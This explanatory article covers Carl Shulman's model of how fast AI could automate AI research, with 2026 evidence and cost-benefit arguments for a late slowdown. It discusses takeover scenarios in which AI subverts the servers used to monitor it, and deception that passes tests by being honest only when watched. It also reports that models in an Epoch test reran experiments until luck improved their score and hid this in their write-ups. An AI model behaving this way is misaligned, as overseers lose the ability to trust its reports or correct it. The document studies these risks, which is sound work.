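# Carl Shulman on the speed of an intelligence explosion and using a lead to slow down

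## Who Carl Shulman is and what the 2023 interviews covered

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI, and each improvement makes the next come sooner. In the classic statement of the idea, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design still better machines, since designing machines is intellectual work, and that human intelligence would fall far behind. Carl Shulman, a researcher who took up the subject in the 2000s, has tried to quantify the process. He set out his model in two interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* on 14 June 2023 and *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* on 26 June. He argued that once AI does much of the work of AI research, years of progress could happen in months, and that it would be worth giving up some of that speed to manage the change better.

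A developer can build a more capable AI system by using more computing power or by using the same computing power more efficiently. *Software progress* is the improvement in algorithms and training methods that makes the second possible. *Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it, so a company that doubles its chips and halves the computing its methods need has four times the effective compute. A *doubling time* is how long a quantity, such as software efficiency, takes to double. An *automated researcher* is an AI system, or many copies of one, doing work that human AI researchers did before. Whether automated researchers would set off an intelligence explosion depends on the *input-output curve*, which is how much more research effort each further doubling of performance takes, and on *bottlenecks*, which are inputs that limit the pace because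 they do not grow with the number of automated researchers. A likely bottleneck is the construction of chip factories, which can take years.

*Alignment* means making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its developers and society intend. An *AI takeover* is AI systems seizing control from human governments and institutions. A company's or country's *lead* is the time a rival would need to reach its current capability. A *slowdown* means deliberately advancing AI capability more slowly than one could, and a *pause* is a slowdown that stops progress entirely. A slowdown is *unilateral* if one actor does it alone, and *coordinated* if several do it under an agreement or common rules.

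### Shulman's work

Shulman studied philosophy at Harvard and law at New York University, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. He worked at a law firm and at the hedge fund Clarium Capital. He was also a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre for studying risks from advanced AI, and directed careers research at 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good through their work. By the time of the interviews he was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He already held the Oxford post in August 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *Carl Shulman, Research Associate, Future of Humanity Institute* (2016), a record of a conversation on farm animal welfare.

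That breadth is typical of him. He told Patel that he looked for dangers that could cause a global catastrophe by going through the major scientific fields, then the industries that US statistical agencies recognise, and listing the doomsday scenarios associated with each in a big spreadsheet. He ruled out most of them after examining them. For example, the death of every honeybee would only slightly reduce humanity's food supply. Nuclear war, biological weapons and AI remained plausible threats, and he came to work mostly on AI.

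His papers on AI include one with the philosopher Nick Bostrom on what we can learn from evolution about how hard AI is to build. Fabiano and ignoranceprior, in *Carl Shulman*, also list *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*, which they summarise as arguing that human-level AI is highly probable before 2060. Around 2013, at MIRI, he used data mainly from Intel and other large chipmakers to study how much extra research effort each gain in chip performance had required. This input-output curve became the core of his case in 2023. Some of his other work led to the 2023 report on the speed of AI takeoff by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy. Shulman advised on the report but credited Davidson with carrying it forward.

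He has since gone back into finance. Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* that Leopold Aschenbrenner had hired him as director of research at Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on the growth of AI. In 2023 Shulman had told Patel that he held investments in the wider industry but none in AI labs, to avoid conflicts of interest. The newer job gives him a larger stake in AI's growth. In early 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek set off a sell-off in AI stocks. One of the fund's advisers told Goldman that Aschenbrenner and Shulman judged the panic an overreaction and bought, which is indirect evidence of what Shulman believed at the time.

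### The interviews

Patel recorded about eight hours of conversation and split it into two parts. The first part covers Shulman's model of the intelligence explosion: whether AI systems can do AI research, what primate brains imply about scale, when the process might start, and how fast AI-directed factories could multiply robots. It ends with alignment. The second part covers how a takeover could happen and how likely it is, how developers might detect deception in a system smarter than themselves, and whether governments could coordinate. It then covers the far future, the failure of financial markets to price in explosive growth, and interstellar war.

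A further interview, for the 80,000 Hours podcast, came out in two parts in 2024. In *I'm interviewing Carl Shulman*, Wiblin (2023), the host, asked for questions on 8 December and said he planned to record the conversation the following week, so some of the views in it are probably closer in time to the Patel interviews than the release date implies. The first part, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, covers a world in which AI systems do almost all the work, and economists' objections to that picture. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) The second part covers government: AI advisers that officials could trust, the danger of coups once armies run on AI, treaties, and why Shulman opposed voluntary pauses by AI companies but saw a stronger case for binding international controls later.

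### Why he expected it soon

Nobody knew in 2023 how much computation it would take to train a system that could replace human researchers, but Shulman thought one could at least set lower and upper bounds. At the low end, he found it hard to believe that the field's first computers, with about as much computation as a fruit fly's brain performs in a minute, could have been enough. The high end was the computation evolution used to produce human brains by brute-force trial and error. Engineers should need less, because their training methods correct the whole network at every step and don't start over with each generation. In the 2000s he spread his probability more or less evenly over the factors of ten in between, with some weight on 10^25 operations, some on 10^30 and some on 10^35. With a spread like that, the chance of success in a given year depends on how many factors of ten developers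 add to their training computation that year.

By 2023, the computing power used for AI was growing quickly. Shulman cited data from the research group Epoch going back to 1952. Measured in factors of ten, a little more than half of the growth took place in the 58 years to 2010, and the rest came after. He expected the current scale-up, if it ran its course, to cover about half of the remaining range of computing power in the next ten years or so. He therefore reasoned that he should put about half of his probability for the arrival of such AI on that period, assuming people ever build it.

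The figure of a half depends on where one sets the upper limit. If the scale-up covers five factors of ten, its share is a half when ten remain and a quarter when twenty remain. (These round numbers are illustrations, not Shulman's.) Besides the even spread, Shulman also counted the rapid gains of language models in favour of an early date.

Spending was the fastest-growing input, and it cannot keep growing at that rate. Shulman quoted Epoch's estimates that hardware efficiency was doubling in about two years, software efficiency in less than one, and budgets in about six months. He did not combine these figures for Patel, but together they imply that effective compute was growing at least elevenfold a year. With flat budgets, by the same figures, it would have grown a little under threefold a year. Growth might have been slower still, since he thought that large budgets also helped researchers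 find better algorithms.

Patel put the cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at $50 million to $100 million. Shulman was sure that companies would spend a billion dollars on a training run. He thought a hundred billion feasible with existing chip factories, because Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, accounted for less than a tenth of the manufacturer TSMC's revenue in 2021, and most of that was not for AI. A trillion-dollar run would require new factories. World economic output is about $100 trillion a year, only a thousand times the cost of the hundred-billion-dollar run. The supply of people is also limited, because AI had been drawing in physicists and other computer scientists, and a field can recruit them only once.

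Shulman argues that progress will slow if the scale-up ends without producing AI that can take over the research, because budgets can then grow only about as fast as the economy. At 2 per cent a year, the rate Patel used, a tenfold increase takes about 116 years, compared with twenty months at the 2023 pace. Chips and algorithms would still improve, but with fewer new people and less new money going into them. This is why Shulman's probability was high for the ten years after 2023 and much lower per year for the rest of the century.

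The argument assumes that scale was the main thing missing. Shulman drew his evidence partly from AI, where larger models had repeatedly overcome what sceptics called fundamental limitations, and partly from biology. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts the neurons in animal brains by dissolving the tissue and counting the cell nuclei that remain. From her results, she describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. It is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans also have a longer childhood in which to learn, which Shulman compared to training a bigger model for longer.

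Patel asked why, if scale is so powerful, other animals did not take the same path as humans. Shulman answered that an animal likely to die young gains little from long learning. A small mammal with an even chance of dying every three months has about one chance in a thousand of living thirty months, so it would almost never get to use a long education. Brains also take energy that might otherwise go to fighting disease or surviving a famine, and the human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's supply. Language and technology made long learning more worthwhile for human ancestors, because a child with teachers gains far more from each year of it. A neural network faces no such penalty, and the cost of training it rises roughly in proportion to the amount of training.

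This is a good argument against the idea that human intelligence needed some special ingredient. It is much weaker evidence about how much computing power is required, and so about dates. The paper with Bostrom was about another problem, a selection effect. Intelligent beings can only ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve on planets where it did, so our own existence is weak evidence that it was easy. Shulman did not think this effect mattered much, partly because octopuses developed quite sophisticated minds on a separate branch of the evolutionary tree.

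### His estimate of an AI takeover

Shulman put the chance of an AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. In the 2000s he might have said 10 per cent, partly because he expected people to have more time to prepare. He had hoped for forty or fifty years, but after about fifteen the technology was moving very fast. The estimate covers the overthrow of governments by force or trickery and excludes futures in which people freely decide to share their society with AI. Most of the scenarios he described begin with AI systems subverting the computers that people use to monitor and retrain them.

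He was open about how unusual his views were. He said the median AI researcher in a recent survey gave about a 5 per cent chance of an outcome roughly as bad as extinction, and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a few per cent or less. But he put the estimate of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, at 95 per cent or higher.

Much of Shulman's worry comes from the short timetable. Some safety problems may appear only in systems near human level, and by then an intelligence explosion could be well under way, leaving very little time to solve them. Patel was surprised that Shulman was not more pessimistic.

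One reason is that the early systems may turn out well motivated. Before developers reach dangerous capabilities, they will build weaker systems that understand less about their own situation. They can test these systems in situations designed to bring out even a slight tendency to deceive, and train it away. A weaker AI will make mistakes about when it would get caught, whereas one that always knew could pass every test by being honest only when observed. Shulman pointed out that simple rewards such as food leave humans with motives that mostly point in the right direction, and developers can apply far more pressure than evolution did.

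If that fails, humans would still control the servers and the training process, and could use AI systems they do not trust to help finish the alignment work, for example by building lie detectors that read a network's internal activity. Spot checks are more effective here than in policing. Catching one crime in a million does not deter criminals, but checking a thousand random samples of AI-written code and retraining on the results changes every copy of the next model. Shulman granted that the systems may become too clever and too numerous to supervise, that computer security is much worse than physical security, and that the plan relies on methods nobody had yet developed. A faster explosion also makes this fallback less useful, because it leaves less time to do the alignment work before the AI systems find a way out of human control.

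### Why he spoke publicly

For years Shulman avoided discussing parts of this in public, including the details of a takeover, because he feared that some listeners would notice the military advantage and ignore the shared danger. He thought that earlier warnings, such as Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, had probably sped up AI progress. But they also brought people into alignment research and AI policy, so unlike Yudkowsky, he did not think they had done more harm than good.

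By 2023 Shulman saw less to gain from silence. Advanced AI looked much closer than he would have guessed a decade earlier, and policymakers were already discussing it. He wanted economists and others to examine the model, which almost nobody was using. He also thought governments would have to set common safety rules, because companies competing for profit would otherwise cut corners. Leaders could not do this well, he thought, without knowing what they would be giving up. A politician who believes restraint means giving up a few chatbots will not see why alignment needs so much preparation, or why countries need ways to verify one another's promises before military rivalry leads them to race.

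## How automated research could speed itself up

Research usually gets harder as a technology matures, but as AI improves, it could also supply more researchers. In Shulman's model, whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

### The input-output curve

Shulman's best data came from computer chips. He told Patel that, over the period the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied, the computing a dollar could buy rose about a millionfold, while the investment and labour needed to keep up the gains rose 18-fold. A millionfold gain is about 20 doublings and an 18-fold rise is about 4.2, so the industry got between four and five doublings of performance for each doubling of research effort. That return counts against the conclusion, which some people draw from the 18-fold rise, that progress will stop.

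Better chips would increase the number of AI researchers, though not human ones, because twice the computing power can run twice as many copies. By Shulman's figures, each doubling of chip performance made the next about 16 per cent harder. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, the next would have taken only about 58 per cent as long as the one before. The process speeds up whenever doubling research effort more than doubles performance.

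For software, Shulman cited work by Tamay Besiroglu and collaborators, who tracked research effort through papers, citations and employment. The number of people working on AI software took several years to double, while the software's efficiency doubled faster. If, for illustration, the workforce doubled every two years and efficiency every eight months, each doubling of effort would yield three doublings of efficiency, and each of those would take about 26 per cent more effort than the one before. Shulman's own range for this increase was 25 to 35 per cent.

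This evidence is weaker than the evidence on chips. As Shulman acknowledged, some of what looks like software progress is a by-product of growing computing power, for example because larger models can be more efficient. That part would slow down if the supply of chips stopped growing.

### Why software comes first

A new chip design takes months to reach production and doesn't improve the chips already in use, whereas a better algorithm can run on all of them at once. Shulman therefore expected software to lead the speedup, although he thought AI would help with chip design too.

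Shulman's figures allow a rough calculation that he did not do in the interview. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and each doubling of software efficiency doubles the AI workforce. If each doubling takes 30 per cent more effort than the last, it takes 1.3 ÷ 2 = 0.65 times as long. Starting from Shulman's figure of eight months, the doublings take 8 months, 5.2, 3.4, 2.2 and so on, and the sixth takes less than one. An infinite series of these doublings would take 8 ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 23 months. No technology can double infinitely many times, so some limit has to end the process before then.

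The table shows how the result changes with the extra effort. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain in efficiency.

| Extra effort for each doubling | Time compared with the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.63 times | 21 months |
| 30% | 0.65 times | 23 months |
| 35% | 0.68 times | 24 months |
| 60% | 0.80 times | 36 months |
| 100% | the same | 80 months |
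| 120% | 1.10 times | 127 months |

Any figure in Shulman's range gives roughly the same result, with nearly seven years of progress at the old pace taking about two. If the figure is above 100 per cent, each doubling takes longer than the last and there is no explosion. The calculation also assumes that an algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a model halves the compute needed to run it, which will not always be true.

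Shulman described a steeper path, with the doubling time falling from eight months to four, then two, then one. He offered these as rough stages on the way to human-level AI, and more than one doubling could happen between stages. If the time halved with every doubling, research capacity would have to grow 2.6-fold each time, given the 30 per cent increase in difficulty.

There are two reasons to expect research capacity to grow faster than the number of AI copies. As AI improves, it can take over more of the research, and Shulman suggested that an early productivity boost of 50 or 100 per cent might become 200 per cent at the next step. Developers can also use their gains to train larger and more capable models. Shulman therefore called a count of copies a lower bound. Davidson's 2023 report models these ideas and lets readers enter their own estimates of the rate of software progress, the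 returns to extra research and the effect of scaling up models.

### When the process starts

Shulman looked for the point at which AI contributes about as much to AI research as people do, raising their productivity by 50 to 100 per cent. A 100 per cent boost would cut an eight-month doubling time to four months, and a 50 per cent boost to a little over five. In his example, fax machines made office workers perhaps 0.1 per cent more productive, which was too small a gain to start an intelligence explosion.

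AI could reach this point while still much worse than people at parts of the job. Because AI is cheap, developers can run a weak model thousands of times and take the majority answer, or have it search through many possible solutions. They can also use it for work that no company would pay people to do. For example, an AI system could write a billion programming exercises, run its solutions and learn from which ones pass.

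An AI that matched people at everything would come much later in the process. Shulman pointed out that existing factories made tens of millions of advanced AI chips a year. He thought that if each chip ran software as efficient as a human mind, it could do the work of 40 or more existing researchers, because it would work around the clock, have far more training than any person and perform at the level of the best researchers. That would be like going from tens of thousands of researchers to hundreds of millions.

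### From software to chips and robots

The software stage ends when researchers approach the best algorithms possible for the chips they have. Shulman thought the hardware behind a training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars could by then run tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds. Those minds would already be designing better chips and factories. Even if chip technology had stopped improving, manufacturers could keep making the same design for years and spread its development cost over far more units. He guessed this could make computing up to ten times cheaper before the cost of electricity limited further gains.

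Robots would come next, because physical work would be scarce compared with thinking. At first, AI systems could direct human workers through phones and headsets. Meanwhile, the car industry could convert to making robots, as American factories converted to military production in the Second World War. The industry makes more than 60 million cars a year, and Shulman estimated that the same mass of machinery would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. That is plausible, because 60 million cars weighing one and a half tonnes each would provide 90 kilograms for each robot.

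It is harder to estimate how quickly robots and factories could build more of themselves. A company normally spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years. For the industrial system to double in one year, the company would have to recover that cost within the year, which raises capital costs about tenfold. Shulman thought that mass production, better designs and no longer paying for human expertise could cut costs by about as much. He concluded that the robot population could double in less than a year at first, and later within months.

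Both tenfold figures are rough guesses, and the conclusion holds only if they cancel out. Shulman also pointed to cyanobacteria, the fastest of which can double in a day on sunlight under ideal conditions. They show that self-reproducing systems can grow very fast, but bacteria do not need mines, power stations or thousands of specialised parts.

### What could hold it back

Patel doubted that adding more researchers would keep producing results. Shulman asked why returns should suddenly collapse at today's level of effort when the relationship between effort and progress had held for so long. He compared it with solar power, where climate advocates correctly predicted that prices would fall sharply as investment grew. This is a good argument against a sudden collapse, but it doesn't establish whether the next doubling of software efficiency will take 30 per cent more effort or 110 per cent,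 and the explosion depends on that.

Another doubt was that a million copies of a mediocre model would lack the geniuses found among a million human researchers. Shulman expected developers to use large models as researchers and managers, and many smaller ones for easy tasks. He also noted that AI can run faster than people. If AI systems matched the human research community and ran a hundred times as fast, they could do a century of its work in a year, and he thought a sceptic would need to explain why that wasn't enough to find the next big improvements. But this argument assumes that AI can already do what human researchers do, so it barely applies to the early stages.

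The objection Shulman took most seriously was about bottlenecks. Patel argued that OpenAI's progress depended on a few people such as Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and that automating everyone else's work would not help much. Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation group METR, has modelled a strict bottleneck of this kind, in which faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. For example, if researchers spend half their time coding and the other half on work that AI cannot do, automating all the coding lets them do only twice as much of the other work.

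Shulman agreed that some researchers are worth more than ten times the average. But he thought a lot of AI research is engineering and experiment, and that AI could do so much of some tasks that those tasks would account for a larger share of progress. The stronger the bottlenecks, he said, the more of the gains would come only once AI could do the whole job. So a shortage of top talent could delay the explosion and then make it more sudden.

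A shortage of computing power for experiments would remain even if AI replaced every researcher. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model in which labour and experiments matter equally. The rate of software progress in this model is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the workforce raises that rate by only 41 per cent.

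That changes the calculation above a lot. With 30 per cent extra effort, each doubling now takes about 0.92 times as long as the last, so ten doublings take 56 months instead of 23. The acceleration disappears if the extra effort is more than 41 per cent. But if more efficient software also lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, ten doublings take 23 months again. Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. When Patel brought up the cost of big experiments, Shulman answered that AI could build up its research skill on small networks, programming tasks and short mathematics problems.

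### How much AI speeds up research now

In 2023, researchers at leading labs told Shulman that AI saved them some time on unfamiliar code but helped little with the work they knew best. By November 2026, AI agents were writing code, repairing research systems and running experiments, according to the *Technical primer* of the UK's AI Security Institute. In some projects they also proposed and tested their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judged the results. Anthropic said in June that humans made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the direction of work, The Decoder reported. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months, according to a company statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*. OpenAI cautioned that such figures measure the use of AI, not research progress.

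The most direct evidence on progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

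If so, AI was adding about 70 per cent to Anthropic's overall rate of progress (80 per cent of the extra 0.9). Its effect on the researchers' productivity must have been larger, because much of that progress comes from growing computing power. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic has passed Shulman's starting threshold. The lowest estimate, 1.1, would probably put it below the threshold.

Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, estimated how much larger the effect on researchers was. If software previously supplied between half and two-thirds of progress, it has to advance 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She used a range of 2 to 3 and assumed that labour and experiments matter equally, which implies four to nine times as much research labour. She then raised her estimate to about ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff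 informally reported a figure of about twelve. If labour matters more than experiments, a smaller boost would be enough.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, citing the risk of helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump in capability and otherwise steady progress. The case for a sustained acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released. There are also causes of faster progress besides automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thought that factors other than AI assistance had probably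 contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Anthropic's account moved closer to METR's. In the public version of an August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Cotra writes that by early November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is double the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. She thought Anthropic had already met it. OpenAI and Google have their own thresholds, which are not directly comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) put the GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" level for self-improvement, and FutureSearch reports that Google put Gemini 4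 Argon below both of its levels for automating AI research.

AI does much worse when it has to invent something by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch in which two models tried to match a recent human-designed training method that they had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15 per cent after allowing for how much its changes slowed down training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

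Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they hid or played this down in their write-ups. People would therefore have to check everything such a system reported, which would reduce the time it saves. Newer models did not fully reproduce the original paper's results, even though they had probably seen the paper during training. Owen and Bye took this as a sign that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. Their test covers only one method, so it is a better guide to the kinds of mistakes models make than to how often they succeed.

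Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result in July with more open-ended questions. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. Their article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues that most benchmarks miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR's main index has the same limitation.

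These failures are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic. Shulman expected the process to start with AI that had obvious weaknesses but made human researchers much more productive, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. It is less clear whether the pace will keep rising. A doubling, averaged over a year, could be a one-time increase or the start of a continuing acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the details of its work on bottlenecks are redacted.

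Cotra points out that even keeping progress at double its old pace would require a growing contribution from AI, because the difficulty of finding new ideas would rise faster while the human workforce grew at about its old rate. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

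## Why Shulman would slow down late rather than early

Near the end of the second interview, Shulman told Patel that governments would need enough breathing room to slow down, not "necessarily right now, although that could be valuable", but when AI comes close to automating AI research. Otherwise, he said, progress would be "far faster than we can handle and far faster than we should want". Earlier, he had said there was "no non-competitive reason" to go through the intelligence explosion in a few months rather than a couple of years.

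He never laid the argument out in steps, but his remarks there, and to Wiblin in the 2024 interview, amount to five premises:

1. Unchecked progress would be fastest once AI does most of the work of AI research.
2. The gravest dangers arrive at about the same time, because AI that can do this work may also be able to hack the servers it runs on, defeat its safeguards or undermine nuclear deterrence.
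3. A month of delay buys more safety then, because researchers have capable systems to study and to help them.
4. Political support for a slowdown is easier to win, because the evidence of danger is clearer.
5. A delay of a year or two costs little compared with the disaster it might prevent.

The argument for slowing down late doesn't depend on extreme speed. Even at the old pace, the last systems before full automation would be more dangerous than earlier ones and more useful to study, though a month would matter less.

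The argument also depends on the assumption that the world will tolerate only a limited amount of delay. Otherwise, developers could slow down both early and late.

### What the time is for

By Shulman's count, a few hundred people were working to prevent an AI catastrophe in 2023, while tens of thousands were making AI more capable. He told Patel that once AI can do research, governments could require developers to spend 50 or even 90 per cent of their AI budgets on alignment, up from less than 1 per cent. Much of the gain would come from obvious work that people had neglected and would not require ideas beyond human understanding.

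He gave examples of experiments whose results people can check. Researchers could train a model to claim that the sky is green while a lie detector monitors it, then keep training to see whether the model learns to beat the detector. They could also give an AI system the keyboard of a computer with no network connection and train it to break in and make a blue banana appear on the screen. People can see whether the banana appears even if they don't understand how the system broke in. They need time to run such tests, act on the results, audit the AI's other work and secure the servers.

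A delay would also let developers use weaker AI, even though the work would take longer. Shulman would rather have many copies of smaller models, each working separately on a small piece of the problem, than a few of the most intelligent systems. A small model working alone would find it harder to write, alongside its assigned work, something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme.

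Patel again doubted that many lesser minds could replace a genius. This time Shulman answered that scientific output rises steeply with ability, but that a much larger group of somewhat less able people would still achieve something. He also thought alignment was closer to engineering than to theoretical physics, because researchers can try things and measure what works. They can do this only while mistakes are recoverable. If a system can seize its own servers, a failed experiment on it may allow no second attempt, which is a reason to do as much of the work as possible on weaker systems first.

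Shulman put humanity's chance of avoiding a takeover at 75 to 80 per cent. He credited roughly half of that chance, or nearly 40 percentage points, to work done at this late stage, and the rest to preparation beforehand. The value of a slowdown depends on how many points an extra year would add, which he did not estimate.

Slowing down would give governments time to adapt, as well as allowing more technical work. If AI produced centuries of inventions within a year, governments would have to deal with new weapons and new political conflicts all at once. Shulman thought managing this better was worth a delay of a year or two.

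### What a delay would cost

Shulman told Patel that if going slower could avert a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, taking one, two or three years instead of a few months would clearly be worth it. He gave no figures for the harm from delay, but it can be estimated roughly. A 10 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives. About 60 million people die each year. On the generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lose 60 million lives and a three-year delay 180 million. The expected number of lives saved would therefore be more than four times the number lost, even with a three-year delay.

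The answer depends mainly on how much risk the delay removes.

| Reduction in risk | Expected lives saved | Longest delay that pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 800 million | 13 years |
| 5 points | 400 million | 6.7 years |
| 2 points | 160 million | 2.7 years |
| 1 point | 80 million | 1.3 years |
| 0.5 points | 40 million | 8 months |

Cutting the risk from 10 per cent to 9 would therefore justify a one-year delay but not a two-year one. Each extra year must also save more lives than it loses. If the first year removed eight points of risk, the second one and a half, and the third only half a point, then the third year would save 40 million lives but lose 60 million, so it would be better to stop after two.

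Delay can also create dangers, such as war or a less careful rival taking the lead. If slowing down added 2.6 points of catastrophic risk a year, a three-year slowdown would not be worth it even if it removed the full ten points.

Other assumptions matter less. If a takeover killed half of humanity instead of everyone, the longest worthwhile delay for a ten-point reduction would still be 6.7 years. Counting years of life instead of lives favours waiting if AI doesn't extend lifespans, because the people who die each year are mostly old. Counting future generations also favours waiting, since extinction would prevent them from existing.

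Bostrom (2026), Shulman's former co-author, studies the same trade-off in much more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considering only the interests of people alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People now have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that success would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch at once or never, launching would increase the life expectancy of people alive today as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 per cent.

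The option of waiting changes this. In his basic timing model, the risk at launch falls with time as p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. Until launch, people die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year. After a successful launch the rate is m₁, or 1/1,400. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. For a 10 per cent risk that halves every year, the formula gives a wait of 1.6 years, which leaves a risk of 3.4 per cent. If safety work removes only a tenth of the risk each year, the best wait is zero. (The inputs are illustrations, not Bostrom's.)

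But the model's death rate is too high for judging short delays. Bostrom chose an annual rate of 1 in 40 to match an average remaining life expectancy of 40 years. For 8 billion people, that means 200 million deaths in the first year, while his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million. With a realistic rate of 0.75 per cent, the best wait rises from 1.6 years to 3.4 in the first example, and from zero to almost five years in the second.

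Bostrom's fuller model separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between its creation and its full deployment. He assumes a "safety windfall" once researchers have the real system to work on, with safety work progressing very rapidly for weeks or months, then fast for about a year, and more slowly after that. For a wide range of risks, the best pause lasts months or a few years. In many cases it is also best to hurry through the period before AGI to reach the windfall sooner. Bostrom condenses this into the advice "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

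Bostrom and Shulman agree that time is worth more late than early, but Bostrom assumes this in his model, so his results can't confirm it. They also place the pause at different times. The dangers Shulman describes begin inside the company, when AI starts to do the research. A developer that used automated researchers to race to AGI, and paused only then, might already have gone through the period that worries Shulman most.

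The mathematician Olle Häggström is much more hostile. In *Full speed ahead*, he treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's own claims are more limited. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said he had set aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk. He also appears to have replied in the online discussion that he would not endorse the paper's focus on existing people as the correct view all things considered.

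### Whether to pause early as well

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Shulman told Wiblin that he did not support it, though he supported a later statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear weapons. He argued that a pause adds the most when AI is powerful and progress is fast. At that point, having two years instead of two months for some alignment tasks, or even six months instead of two, could make an enormous difference.

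He thought an early pause might even do harm. The companies most worried about safety would be the most likely to join a voluntary one, and they would lose ground to the least worried. Countries that paused alone would lose influence in the same way. And because the letter covered only the training of large models, others could keep building chip factories and data centres. All this could make the race closer later and leave less time to be careful. He said a pause, especially a voluntary one, might use up the opportunity for a later and more important one.

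Wiblin also raised a political objection to an early pause. He suggested that people worried about AI should ask for policies that add a lot of safety without greatly annoying everyone else, and that a six-month ban does the reverse. Shulman agreed, and put an early pause far down his list of requests. He preferred intense work on alignment and giving governments the ability to limit reckless corner-cutting by companies. He also welcomed the 2023 US executive order that made developers report on their training of powerful models, because it helped the government notice danger while keeping the option of a later pause.

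He was more open to a binding international agreement. He said he "might have a different view" of a pause backed by all the great powers, and he thought the best outcome might be an international deal to regulate the pace of development when AI is close to automating research.

People on both sides of the pause debate disagree about how far his objection goes. One campaigner for a pause says Shulman told her privately he meant that unilateral pauses would be bad. Another participant replied that, judging by the interview, he would still want a universal pause later rather than now. The transcript partly supports both readings. His worry about losing ground applies only to pauses that some developers or countries don't join, but his main point, that time is worth more later, applies to any pause. He left open whether he would have supported a binding pause in 2023.

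Much of the dispute is about how an early pause affects the chance of a late one. Suppose a year's pause reduces risk by one percentage point if it comes early and five if it comes late. By the rough figures above, the early pause saves 80 million lives and the late one 400 million, at a loss of 60 million lives each. If both are possible, both are worth doing. The early pause is a mistake only if it lowers the chance of the late one by more than about six percentage points.

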